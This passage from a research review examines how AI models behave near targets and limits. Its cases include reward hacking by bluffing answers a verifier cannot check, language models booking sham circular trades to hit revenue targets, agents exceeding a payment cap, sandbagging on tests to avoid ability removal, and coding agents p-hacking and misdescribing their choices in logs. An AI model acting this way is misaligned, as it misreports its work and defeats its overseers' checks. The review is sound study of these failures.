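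Even training with the stronger verifier made the model's answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, though more complete, which the rubrics rewarded. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who compared the answers without rubrics preferred the original model's.

### When a bluff always pays

A model can also earn a reward by giving an answer that the verifier can't check. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug, but they can't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked when training teaches a model to exploit this.

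In their programming task, the model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. The answer "correct" always earns $b$. The answer "buggy" must include an input on which the program fails, and it earns $r$ if the input works and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff with a guaranteed payment. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, the honest answer earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive training when

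$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a bluff and 2 for a working input, and the model finds a working input 40% of the time. Honest answers then average a reward of 0.8, so training should favour the bluff. If the reward for a working input is 3 instead, honest answers average 1.2 and should persist. The threshold here is a ratio of rewards, not a cutoff on a score. Someone who knew the rewards and cared only about maximising them would make the same comparison, but training doesn't require the model to know them.

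Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven settings. Besides the programming task, they used logic puzzles that reward the answer "this conclusion follows" without requiring a proof, and school maths problems that give a guaranteed reward for "I don't know". They counted a run as honest if, at the end, the model still gave the honest answer or attempted the maths problem at least 60% of the time, and as collapsed if it did so 20% of the time or less. The table shows the closest ratios they found on each side of the threshold, each based on one to four runs.

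| Task | $p$ before training | Every run collapsed at a ratio of | Every run stayed honest at a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic puzzles, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Finding bugs, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
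| Finding bugs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs just below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at the honest task before the bluffs took over. At a ratio of 0.95 on the shorter logic puzzles, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1.

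To confirm this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but improving no longer increased it. Every lottery run below the threshold collapsed. The real checker therefore rewarded further improvement, and near the threshold this improvement could make bluffing less rewarding than answering honestly.

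Above the threshold, the models also behaved differently from someone who simply compared the payoffs. At a ratio of 1.25 on the programming task, they almost stopped reporting bugs before they began to recover. Half of the programs in training had no bug, and learning to call those programs correct made the models more likely to call every program correct. At a ratio of 3, the models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.

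The collapsed models still had information about which answers were right. Before training the models on the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise whether a conclusion followed. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a randomly chosen true conclusion above a false one 92 to 99% of the time. This doesn't show that the models represented the payoffs or the verifier's blind spot, which aiming would require.

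### Robots with a cost limit

Experiments on constrained reinforcement learning measure more directly where a system ends up relative to a limit. A simulated robot earns reward for a task, such as reaching a goal, and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone. Training must keep the average cost per episode below a set limit. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, an influential set of such tasks, for which later researchers commonly used a limit of 25.

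In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster successor with eight tasks and the same limit of 25. They generally trained each method ten times and averaged its final cost over 128 test episodes. One method, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts a penalty on the cost during training. In theory, the average cost settles at the limit if it would exceed the limit without the penalty.

On two of the tasks, steering a robot to a series of goals and making a four-legged robot run, PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty in the same way but uses a different learning algorithm, settled far below the limit, at average costs of 5.4 and 0.4. Without a penalty, that algorithm exceeded the limit on both tasks, so the limit did constrain it. How close a system gets to a limit therefore depends on the training method as well as the limit.

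On two other tasks, the cost stayed below 25 even under ordinary training that ignored it, so the limit had no effect. Tomilin and colleagues also tried PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that it adapted to each. Because they changed the limit in the training software, this shows that training follows a limit but doesn't show whether a trained robot aims for one.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn from what they see in a 3D game, found that PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit but fluctuated as the penalty kept adjusting, so it sometimes exceeded it. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that when the limit was zero, training with Lagrangian methods became unstable and never reached a reasonable reward.

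These results are averages over many episodes, so, as with a limit on the average length of answers, individual episodes needn't land near 25.

The running task also has a second threshold. At the easiest level, the robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 2.62 metres per second. An average cost of 0.4 means that it rarely broke this limit, but it could have been running at 2.6 metres per second or at 1. Only the distribution of speeds would show whether it had learned to stay just below the limit.

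### Token budgets

Developers also train language models to keep their reasoning within a set number of tokens. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each maths problem, choosing a new number between 100 and 4,000 each time. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested length. Missing the request by 500 tokens lowered the reward by 0.15. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps.

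When Aggarwal and Welleck asked the same trained model for 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens, it changed the length of its answers accordingly. On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but answers that were too long and too short cancelled out in that average. The typical error for a single answer (root mean square) was 18%, or nearly 190 tokens for a request of 1,024. Another 500 steps of training reduced the error to 10%.

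The moved-threshold test is meant to detect this behavior, which confirms that training can produce a general tendency to follow a stated number. The tendency carried over less well to other subjects, where average lengths differed from the requested length by 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge questions.

The number in this experiment was a target, however, and the model lost reward for outputs that were either longer or shorter. Aggarwal and Welleck also plotted how output lengths were distributed around each requested length, but a cluster around a target is different from the one-sided cluster that a limit would produce.

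The researchers trained a second version of the model to treat the given number of tokens as a maximum. A correct answer earned 0.5 if it was exactly at the limit, more if it was shorter, and gradually less if it was longer. They avoided a sharp cutoff so that every change in length would affect the reward. The resulting model often used as few as half the tokens the first version did. The reward gave it no incentive to stop just inside the limit, since even shorter correct answers earned more.

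*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards at a larger scale, with only five possible limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. A model trained this way would be a good subject for a test with an unfamiliar limit, such as 3,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with budgets of 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens, using an adjustable penalty to enforce each budget. In each case, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it, as theory predicts.

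A fixed budget can also be useless for many problems if its level is wrong for them. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined a set of maths problems on which correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens for easy problems and 7,400 for hard ones. A single budget left about 52% of the problems without a learning signal. Setting a separate budget for each problem, based on the model's own correct answers, reduced this to about 1%. But in training, the best separate budgets shortened answers by only 4.5%, compared with 5.9% for a simple length penalty.

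Token limits can also produce a pile-up, because the software in most training runs cuts off an answer when it reaches a maximum length. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) reports that, with a maximum of 4,096 tokens, about 10% of answers under its two training methods ended exactly at the limit. A histogram of answer lengths would show a sharp spike there, even though the software, not the model, ended these answers.

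Training can shrink such a spike. In *GlyphBench* (2026), the share of answers that reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens fell from 22.55% to 6.54% after reinforcement learning, and the average answer shortened from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. One likely reason is that answers cut off at the limit rarely contain a solution, so training favours answers that finish well before it.

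## Experiments that give models a target or a limit

Aggarwal and Welleck's model followed the requested length because training had rewarded it for doing so. Experimenters can also put a threshold in a model's instructions, or in the documents it works with, without changing its training. Any adjustment to the threshold must then come from the model reading it. Researchers have tried this with targets to exceed and limits to stay under.

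### A revenue target for coffee roasters

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small coffee market in which two farmers, two roasters and two shops trade with one another. A language model runs each of the six firms and can message any other firm and agree on any price. When told only to maximise profit over 90 days, none of the eight models tested as a roaster traded with the rival roaster or wrote to it.

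In a second set of experiments, the researchers shortened the runs to 30 days and gave both roasters a target, either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income (profit after all costs). According to the instructions, the board would replace a manager who missed the target, nothing else counted, and the manager could choose the method. No model had reached either figure in 30 days without a target, and the best average income had been $4,324. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster in every run, and one of four models ran the other. Neither roaster knew that its rival had a target too.

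GPT-6 Astra's solution was for the two roasters to sell each other the same goods at an absurd price. In one run with the revenue target, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. Payment was due in 90 days, long after the run ended.

A similar swap raised reported income, because the simulation's accounts counted a sale as revenue on delivery but treated purchased coffee as an asset until the buyer used or sold it. Two roasters each sold the other one kilogram of raw coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each booked almost $12,000 of income. One later turned down real orders from both shops, because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first.

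The swap could happen only if a partner agreed to it. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which it took place at an inflated price. For the runs in the last column, the simulation revalued all stock at the end and wrote down anything overpriced, which removed most of the gain.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
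| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given the same targets but never took part. In one reply it objected that the revenue would have no economic substance. With three runs per combination, the difference between Kimi and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

#### How far past the target they landed

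When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters under the revenue target, the first roaster's revenue was well past it, averaging $34,514, or 73% above the target. The income swap alone brought in about 50% more than its target.

Unlike an exam candidate, who has to work for extra marks, these roasters could raise the price of a swap at no cost, since each owed the other the same amount. They also had a reason to leave a margin, because shipments could arrive short and a seller could bill only for what arrived. At $667 per kilogram, a seller would reach $20,000 only if all 30 kg arrived. In one run, a roaster proposed $800, which would still meet the target if 5 kg were lost. The other raised the price to $1,000, which allowed for a loss of 10 kg, and described this as "a delivery-shortage buffer above the revenue target". The theory predicts a margin for bad luck, and this one was larger because raising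 the price cost nothing.

Both swaps were worth one and a half times their targets, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra worked out the price from the target. If it had pushed revenue up only because revenue was all that counted, it would have had little reason to stop at $1,000 per kilogram. The simulation accepted $12,000 per kilogram in the income experiment, and 30 kg at that price would have brought in $360,000. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two runs, and the model may have chosen a moderate price so that its rival would agree. Repeating the experiment with a revenue target of $40,000 would be a direct version of the moved-threshold test.

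The roasters did land exactly on a different threshold. The end-of-run revaluation set a ceiling price for each kind of coffee, such as $80 per kilogram for roasted specialty coffee, and wrote down stock that a firm had bought for more. Two GPT-6 Astra roasters stopped selling specialty coffee to the shops before the end of the run, which kept recent market prices from lowering the valuation. They then sold their specialty stock to each other at the ceiling price. At a higher price, the buyer would have lost in write-downs whatever extra the seller gained. Their instructions stated the ceiling, and they could set the price precisely. The theory predicts a result exactly at the threshold under these conditions. Sugiura and colleagues describe this behaviour but do not count how often it occurred.

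Under the revenue target, the inflated swaps stopped in all three runs when the instructions included one extra sentence that either announced an outside audit or prohibited trades without economic substance. Average revenue then fell to about $17,300, short of the target, even though the roasters sold real coffee below cost and lost between $2,000 and $4,000 on average. These losses didn't count against the roasters, so they had no reason to avoid them even when they couldn't reach the target.

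### A satisfaction score with a step in it

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in a simulated customer-service department with several thresholds. One customer makes five complaints within a quarter, and a different agent handles each one. An agent can pay the customer up to $20 without approval. Larger payments need approval from a finance agent instructed to refuse by default. The company handbook also caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but agents can find this rule only by searching for it, and no software enforces it.

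The company judges its agents partly on customer satisfaction, which rises by two points, up to a maximum of five, once a payment reaches a threshold between $10 and $15 that depends on the problem. Paying more than the threshold adds nothing, and paying nothing lowers satisfaction by one point. If agents knew the threshold and wanted to satisfy the customer as cheaply as possible, their payments should cluster exactly there, with few just below.

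In one episode that Ma and colleagues describe, the agents paid $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15. Five payments are too few to establish a cluster, and even a clear cluster at $10, $15 or $20 would be hard to interpret because these are round numbers. Marathon runners aim for round-number finishing times even when no evaluator is involved. A step at $13 would be a better test, because few people or models would pay $13 for any other reason.

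It would also matter how an agent learned where the step was. The satisfaction score appears when the agent closes the complaint, after it has made its only allowed payment to that customer. An agent that didn't already know where the step was would have to guess, so it could be aiming for the step even if its payments were spread out above $15.

The result is clearer for the $40 cap, which total payments exceeded in 47 of 60 episodes, even though every individual payment in those episodes was within the $20 limit. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each broke the cap in two of six episodes, and five of the ten models broke it in all six. In the episode above, the last two agents checked the records and saw that the total had already reached $40 and $50 respectively, but both still paid.

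A written limit does not make results cluster below it if ignoring it has no consequence. A reluctant finance agent backed the $20 limit, but nothing happened when agents ignored the cap. Checking earlier payments also took six simulated minutes, and agents had a target of six to ten minutes for the whole complaint.

Ma and colleagues then had another agent redesign the workflow's controls and reran the workflow with one model. The total stayed within $40 in all 20 new episodes. If a control like this blocks excess payments, a cluster of totals at exactly $40 would come from the software, just as answer lengths cluster at the limit when training software cuts off long answers.

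### A limit on test scores

Developers may also restrict a model that proves too capable, so it may have a reason to score below a limit. Earlier experiments on deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, found that models can score lower when their instructions include a reason to do so.

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on arithmetic, school maths, science and programming. Each model could open a file of questions and a document about the evaluation. In the comparison condition, the document described a penalty for low scores. In another, it stated plainly that a score above 50% would lead to removal of the tested ability. A third condition used stronger wording, which Chaudhary chose to maximise the drop in accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers out of 600 questions per condition, or 164 for programming.

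| Model | Task | Low scores penalised | Plain 50% limit | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
| | School maths | 94.7 | 94.5 | 17.5 |
| | Science | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.3 |
| | Programming | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| | School maths | 93.2 | 93.8 | 39.8 |
| | Science | 81.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| | Programming | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
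| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| | School maths | 96.0 | 93.7 | 23.2 |
| | Science | 73.5 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| | Programming | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The plain statement had little effect, even though the models opened the document in every trial. The largest drop was 4.4 percentage points, for Llama on arithmetic, and every score stayed far above 50%. With the stronger wording, arithmetic scores dropped far below 50%. The limit varied between versions of the stronger document. GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic version set it at 3 correct answers out of 10, but a score of 4% is far below that too.

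A model aiming to land just under a 50% limit would have to answer nearly half of the questions correctly, either by keeping count or by answering wrongly at random about half of the time. Each example of reasoning that Chaudhary published deals with one question. A model that decides on each question separately that a correct answer is too risky will get almost everything wrong, wherever the limit is.

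The choice of wording makes the study even less suitable for detecting scores just under a limit. Wording that led a model to score 5% would have been chosen over wording that led it to score 48%. The low scores therefore show how much wording can lower these models' scores, but not how far below the limit a model would score if it were free to choose its own margin.

Some scores did end up near 50%, such as GPT-4o-mini's 54.9% on programming, but probably because the model's attempts to underperform often failed. In 63% of the programming problems that it had solved in the comparison condition, its response stated an intention to fail but the submitted code worked. The corresponding share for science questions was 78%. In one case, the response stated that it would give a wrong answer and then gave the right one. An average close to a limit can therefore come from a model that tries to fail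 every question but often answers correctly.

### Strategy, obedience or confusion

Chaudhary interprets the low scores as strategic, meaning that the models understood the consequences of a high score and did badly on purpose to avoid them. Critics of this kind of research want to rule out simpler explanations first. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and rarely used control conditions. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

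Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish a capability from a propensity. If a model underperforms when instructed to, this shows that it can underperform, but not that it tends to do so without instructions. In the experiment with the 50% limit, the model may simply have treated an emphatic document as an order to score low. It may also have answered badly because the document confused it.

Confusion is a poor explanation for some of the scores. The published arithmetic questions offer four answers, so guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4o-mini's 4.0% and Llama's 8.3% are far below that, and consistently avoiding the right answer usually requires knowing it. Claude's 26.5% could be guesswork. A model can also score very low because it gives no valid answer. Chaudhary left a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, out of the final tests because this seemed to be why it scored zero on two tasks.

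Obedience to instructions is harder to rule out. Chaudhary offers several arguments against it, including that the plain statement also gave the limit, so a model that merely followed instructions should have underperformed there too. However, the plain statement only described a consequence, and a model could reasonably treat stronger wording as a firmer instruction.

Chaudhary also examined 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly in the comparison condition but wrongly under the stronger wording. In 99.3% of these cases, the model's written reasoning showed signs of deliberate underperformance or awareness of the evaluation, and replacing it with reasoning from the comparison condition restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer, but weaker evidence of motive, because the replacement reasoning typically included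 the correct answer, which the model only had to copy. The original reasoning would also mention the limit and a plan to answer wrongly if the model were following an instruction to stay under that limit.

The remaining argument is that a model following an order should underperform equally on easy and hard tasks, whereas these models often failed to carry out their stated plan on harder ones. This pattern fits both explanations, because a hard task can make either an order or a strategy harder to carry out.

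Other researchers who favour the strategic interpretation also rely on what models write while reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether this text reflects how a model reaches its answer. In one study they review, models often changed their answers to match a hint but mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30% of cases.

The coffee experiment meets more of the critics' demands. It counts every run, compares several rival models and varies the accounting rule to see whether behaviour changes too. Confusion does not easily explain why the inflated swaps became rare when revaluation made them unprofitable. The swaps could still be obedience, since the instructions required the roasters to hit the target and left the method open. But GPT-6 Astra was also using a strategy, because nobody told it to swap coffee with a rival and it had to work out how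 the accounts would record the trade.

A model that obeys a stated limit is still steering towards a threshold, so when testing whether models steer, ruling out confusion matters more than separating obedience from strategy. That distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do without such an instruction.

A moved-threshold test would set the limit in Chaudhary's document at 30%, 50% or 70% and leave the rest of the wording unchanged. A model that scored 4% at every limit would be responding to the warning but not to the limit's value.

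## People and AI agents at the 0.05 significance threshold

Experimenters made up the coffee roasters' revenue target and the 50% limit on test scores, so there is no record of how people behave at those thresholds. The 0.05 significance threshold allows a closer comparison of people and AI agents. Researchers have worked under it for decades, and AI agents now do the same kind of analysis under it, in some experiments on the same dataset.

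The 0.05 threshold applies to the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to test whether it is biased. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads, or 40 or fewer, about 5.7% of the time, so 60 heads has a p-value of 0.057, while 61 heads has a p-value of 0.035. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less makes a result *statistically significant*. Getting 61 heads instead of 60 therefore lets someone report that the coin is biased, although the evidence is almost the same.

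Here the p-value is the score, and landing just past the threshold means getting a p-value just below 0.05. If there is no real effect and the analyst chose the analysis before seeing the data, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and about 1% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. An experimenter who gives analysts data with no real effect therefore knows how the p-values should be distributed if the analysts are honest. Researchers who study taxpayers or schools have to estimate the equivalent distribution.

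### P-hacking and publication bias

*P-hacking* means trying or adjusting analyses until one is significant, then reporting that one. It includes steering, as when an economist removes unusual observations one at a time until the p-value falls from 0.06 to 0.048, and selection, as when an economist tests 20 outcomes and reports only the significant one. *Publication bias* is selection by journals, which accept significant results more readily, so many nonsignificant ones remain unpublished.

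Selective publication and p-hacking both leave more published results just below 0.05 than just above it. If journals received only honest studies and rejected every result above 0.05, the published p-values would stop at the cutoff, but there would be no more of them between 0.04 and 0.05 than honest research produces. P-hacking adds results in that range. Counting the results on either side of the cutoff can't distinguish the two, so researchers test for bunching, which means more results just below the cutoff than honest research would produce.

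In 2016, the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues published an analysis of about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The missing results amounted to 10 to 20% of the narrowly significant ones. If journals only preferred stronger results, they would publish fewer weak ones, but this would not create a surplus just below 0.05. The team therefore concluded that researchers were choosing analyses that gave significant results.

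Initial submissions provide more direct evidence because journals have not yet filtered them. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, found significant bunching in these manuscripts. Editors were more likely to reject papers with narrowly significant results before review, while reviewers favoured significant results. Overall, peer review had little effect on the distribution. Most of the bunching therefore arises before submission, but some of it could still be selection, because researchers who expect rejection may never write up insignificant results.

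In drug trials, by contrast, a 2020 study by Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani found no general pile-up of narrowly significant results in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. It did find a jump at the cutoff in small companies' late-stage trials. Late-stage trials had more significant results than earlier ones, but for large companies nearly all of this excess came from continuing to test the drugs that had done well so far, which is sensible and doesn't require anyone to adjust an analysis.

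#### Why p-hacking may leave no pile-up

Brodeur and other colleagues extended the economics research in 2020 to 25 journals and compared research methods. Narrowly significant results were 7 to 10% more common in studies that used instrumental variables, which infer cause and effect without an experiment, than in randomised trials and one other method. The statistics blog Data Colada objected that this doesn't show that randomised trials are more trustworthy, because p-hacking causes bunching only when the p-value changes little from one analysis to the next.

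In slow p-hacking, each change to the analysis moves the p-value only a little, as when an economist removes one observation at a time. She stops soon after the p-value crosses the cutoff, so it lands just below 0.05. In fast p-hacking, she switches to an unrelated comparison each time. If there is no real effect, each switch moves the p-value by 33 percentage points on average, and it could easily jump from 0.36 to 0.001. Data Colada simulated both kinds, and each raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking produced a pile-up of p-values just below 0.05.

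The same distinction matters for an agent that can run dozens of analyses in minutes. If it tries unrelated analyses on data with no effect and stops at the first significant one, its significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If it instead runs 20 analyses and reports the lowest p-value, the extra searching moves its significant results away from the cutoff, with only 13% between 0.04 and 0.05 and 28% below 0.01.

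### Agents asked for a compelling finding

A *coding agent* is a language model that can open files and write and run programs. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave such agents simulated data from an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study and let the agent choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis.

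Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. If the 18 outcome measurements were independent, testing all of them would produce at least one significant result by chance 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through different groups of participants or different versions of the analysis.

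Each analysis was sound on its own. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on fresh data with no effect, only 4.1 to 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. The agents produced false findings by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. GPT-6-Luna behaved similarly on data from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect, reporting a significant result for 97% of the 102 datasets.

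The prompt encouraged the agent to search for a significant result, because it called for a compelling finding and a null result is hardly compelling. It also required the agent to discuss the exploratory nature of its finding, so reporting a significant result was not necessarily misleading. People given the same prompt might search just as hard.

#### Replaying the agent

An outsider can rarely find out what a human analyst would have reported if the data had come out differently, but Gunsilius and colleagues could test this directly with an AI agent. They drew many smaller samples from the data, ran the agent's chosen analysis on each, and split the samples into two groups by whether the p-value was higher than in the original analysis. They then ran a fresh agent on samples from both groups and counted how often it chose the same analysis.

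If the choice doesn't depend on the result, the agent should choose that analysis equally often in both groups. Write $p$ for the reported p-value, $a_1$ for how often the agent makes the same choice when the result looks at least as good, and $a_0$ for how often it does so otherwise. The corrected p-value is

$$\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0},$$

which equals $p$ when $a_1=a_0$.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna received a prompt, written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, requesting its most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 other samples. Adjusting for this difference raises the p-value to about 0.030, which is still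 significant but weaker evidence than the agent had reported.

The agent fitted the same model to six welfare questions and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but in its log it called the extra analyses a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replay is better evidence than the log because it measures what the agent chose when the results differed.

But the replay can't show whether the agent was aiming for 0.05. An agent that always picks the lowest p-value would behave the same way if journals required 0.01. An experimenter could test this by giving agents the same data and announcing cutoffs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. An agent that searches only until it passes would stop earlier under looser cutoffs and report higher p-values.

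### What it takes to make an agent p-hack

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, tested how agents respond to pressure for a particular result. They ran 640 sessions, with two agents analysing data from four papers under eight prompts, ten times each. The agents refused to p-hack when asked openly, but did so when a prompt presented the same search as a legitimate part of the analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, summarise research of this kind as finding that neutral instructions or a hint at the desired direction shift results only modestly, while explicit prompting inflates estimates.

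*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes similar requests in ordinary use at Meta. The company's agent helps employees interpret A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. The paper reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. One employee asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another asked for valid reasons to leave out a date whose removal would make the result significant.

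Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions they mean, so the frequency is unknown. The employees knew the cutoff and wanted to pass it, and the agent gave them a way to do so. Each attempt took seconds instead of the hours an analyst used to need. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind.

#### Beliefs that move the analysis

An agent may also shift its results when the prompt gives it an opinion without asking for a particular result. Miao and colleagues told some agents they favoured immigration and others they opposed it, then asked all of them to analyse rigorously whether immigration affects support for welfare. Each agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran ten analyses in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report.

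The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents explored. The gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report, reaching 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration and attitudes were unrelated. Most of these analyses looked sound to reviewers, and the researchers included only those that passed an automated review.

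Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and closely reproduced the result. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 98% of the simulated datasets, so a model that resists an assigned opinion may still go along with a request for a striking result.

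### When the verdict moves and the estimates don't

A scientific analysis usually produces many estimates, and someone has to decide whether together they support the hypothesis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined this decision separately. They asked Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT 5.5, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times under neutral instructions and 20 times under instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

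| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, asked to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, asked to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Chance could easily explain the small changes in the estimates, but not the change in Claude Code's conclusions. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code quoted a rule from the original plan in half of its conclusions. One plan, for example, required at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirming prompt, it quoted such a rule in only two of 20 conclusions. It concluded in favour in at least ten of the 12 runs whose plans gave no explicit criterion.

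Claude Code could drop the rule that would have counted analyses with p-values just below 0.05, so it did not need to find any. Dropping the rule leaves the estimates unchanged, so a check for bunching among them would not detect it.

Only three Claude Code runs loosened a criterion, one of them by treating a p-value of 0.10 as support. Codex was more likely under the confirming prompt to let either of two immigration measures support the hypothesis, but none of its runs raised the significance cutoff to 0.10.

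Since the prompt told the agent to favour the hypothesis, these results show that it followed instructions, not that it would favour the hypothesis unasked. In a separate set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents only that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code then concluded in favour of the hypothesis in five of 20 runs and Codex in four. These increases were small enough to be chance, and the average estimates hardly changed. In one of these runs, Claude Code weakened its rule and reached a favourable verdict at a p-value of exactly 0.050, but a single result at the cutoff could be a coincidence.

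### Data with the signal removed

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). For comparison, they shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The agent analysed every real dataset and every shuffled counterpart 100 times, with small changes such as irrelevant extra columns or a sentence stating that the answer was yes.

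In five of the 11 datasets, the average answer was yes and the answers overlapped little with those on shuffled data. In another five, the average answer was no. The remaining dataset averaged 55.8, a weak yes, but its answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data for the yes to count as well supported. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is poorly supported in six of the datasets, though a single run might still produce a yes.

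The agent therefore often distinguished data from noise when it had a specific question to answer. By contrast, Gunsilius and colleagues saw high rates of false findings when they asked for something compelling, although the models and datasets also differed. A fixed question leaves less room for searching, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

Some errors remained even when the question was fixed. Rewolinski and colleagues observed agents p-hacking by relying on whichever test was most favourable, and also reading too much into estimates that were not significant. The second error does not help an analyst get past the cutoff, so some of the false yes answers probably reflect poor statistical judgment.

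### Misreading results on either side of 0.05

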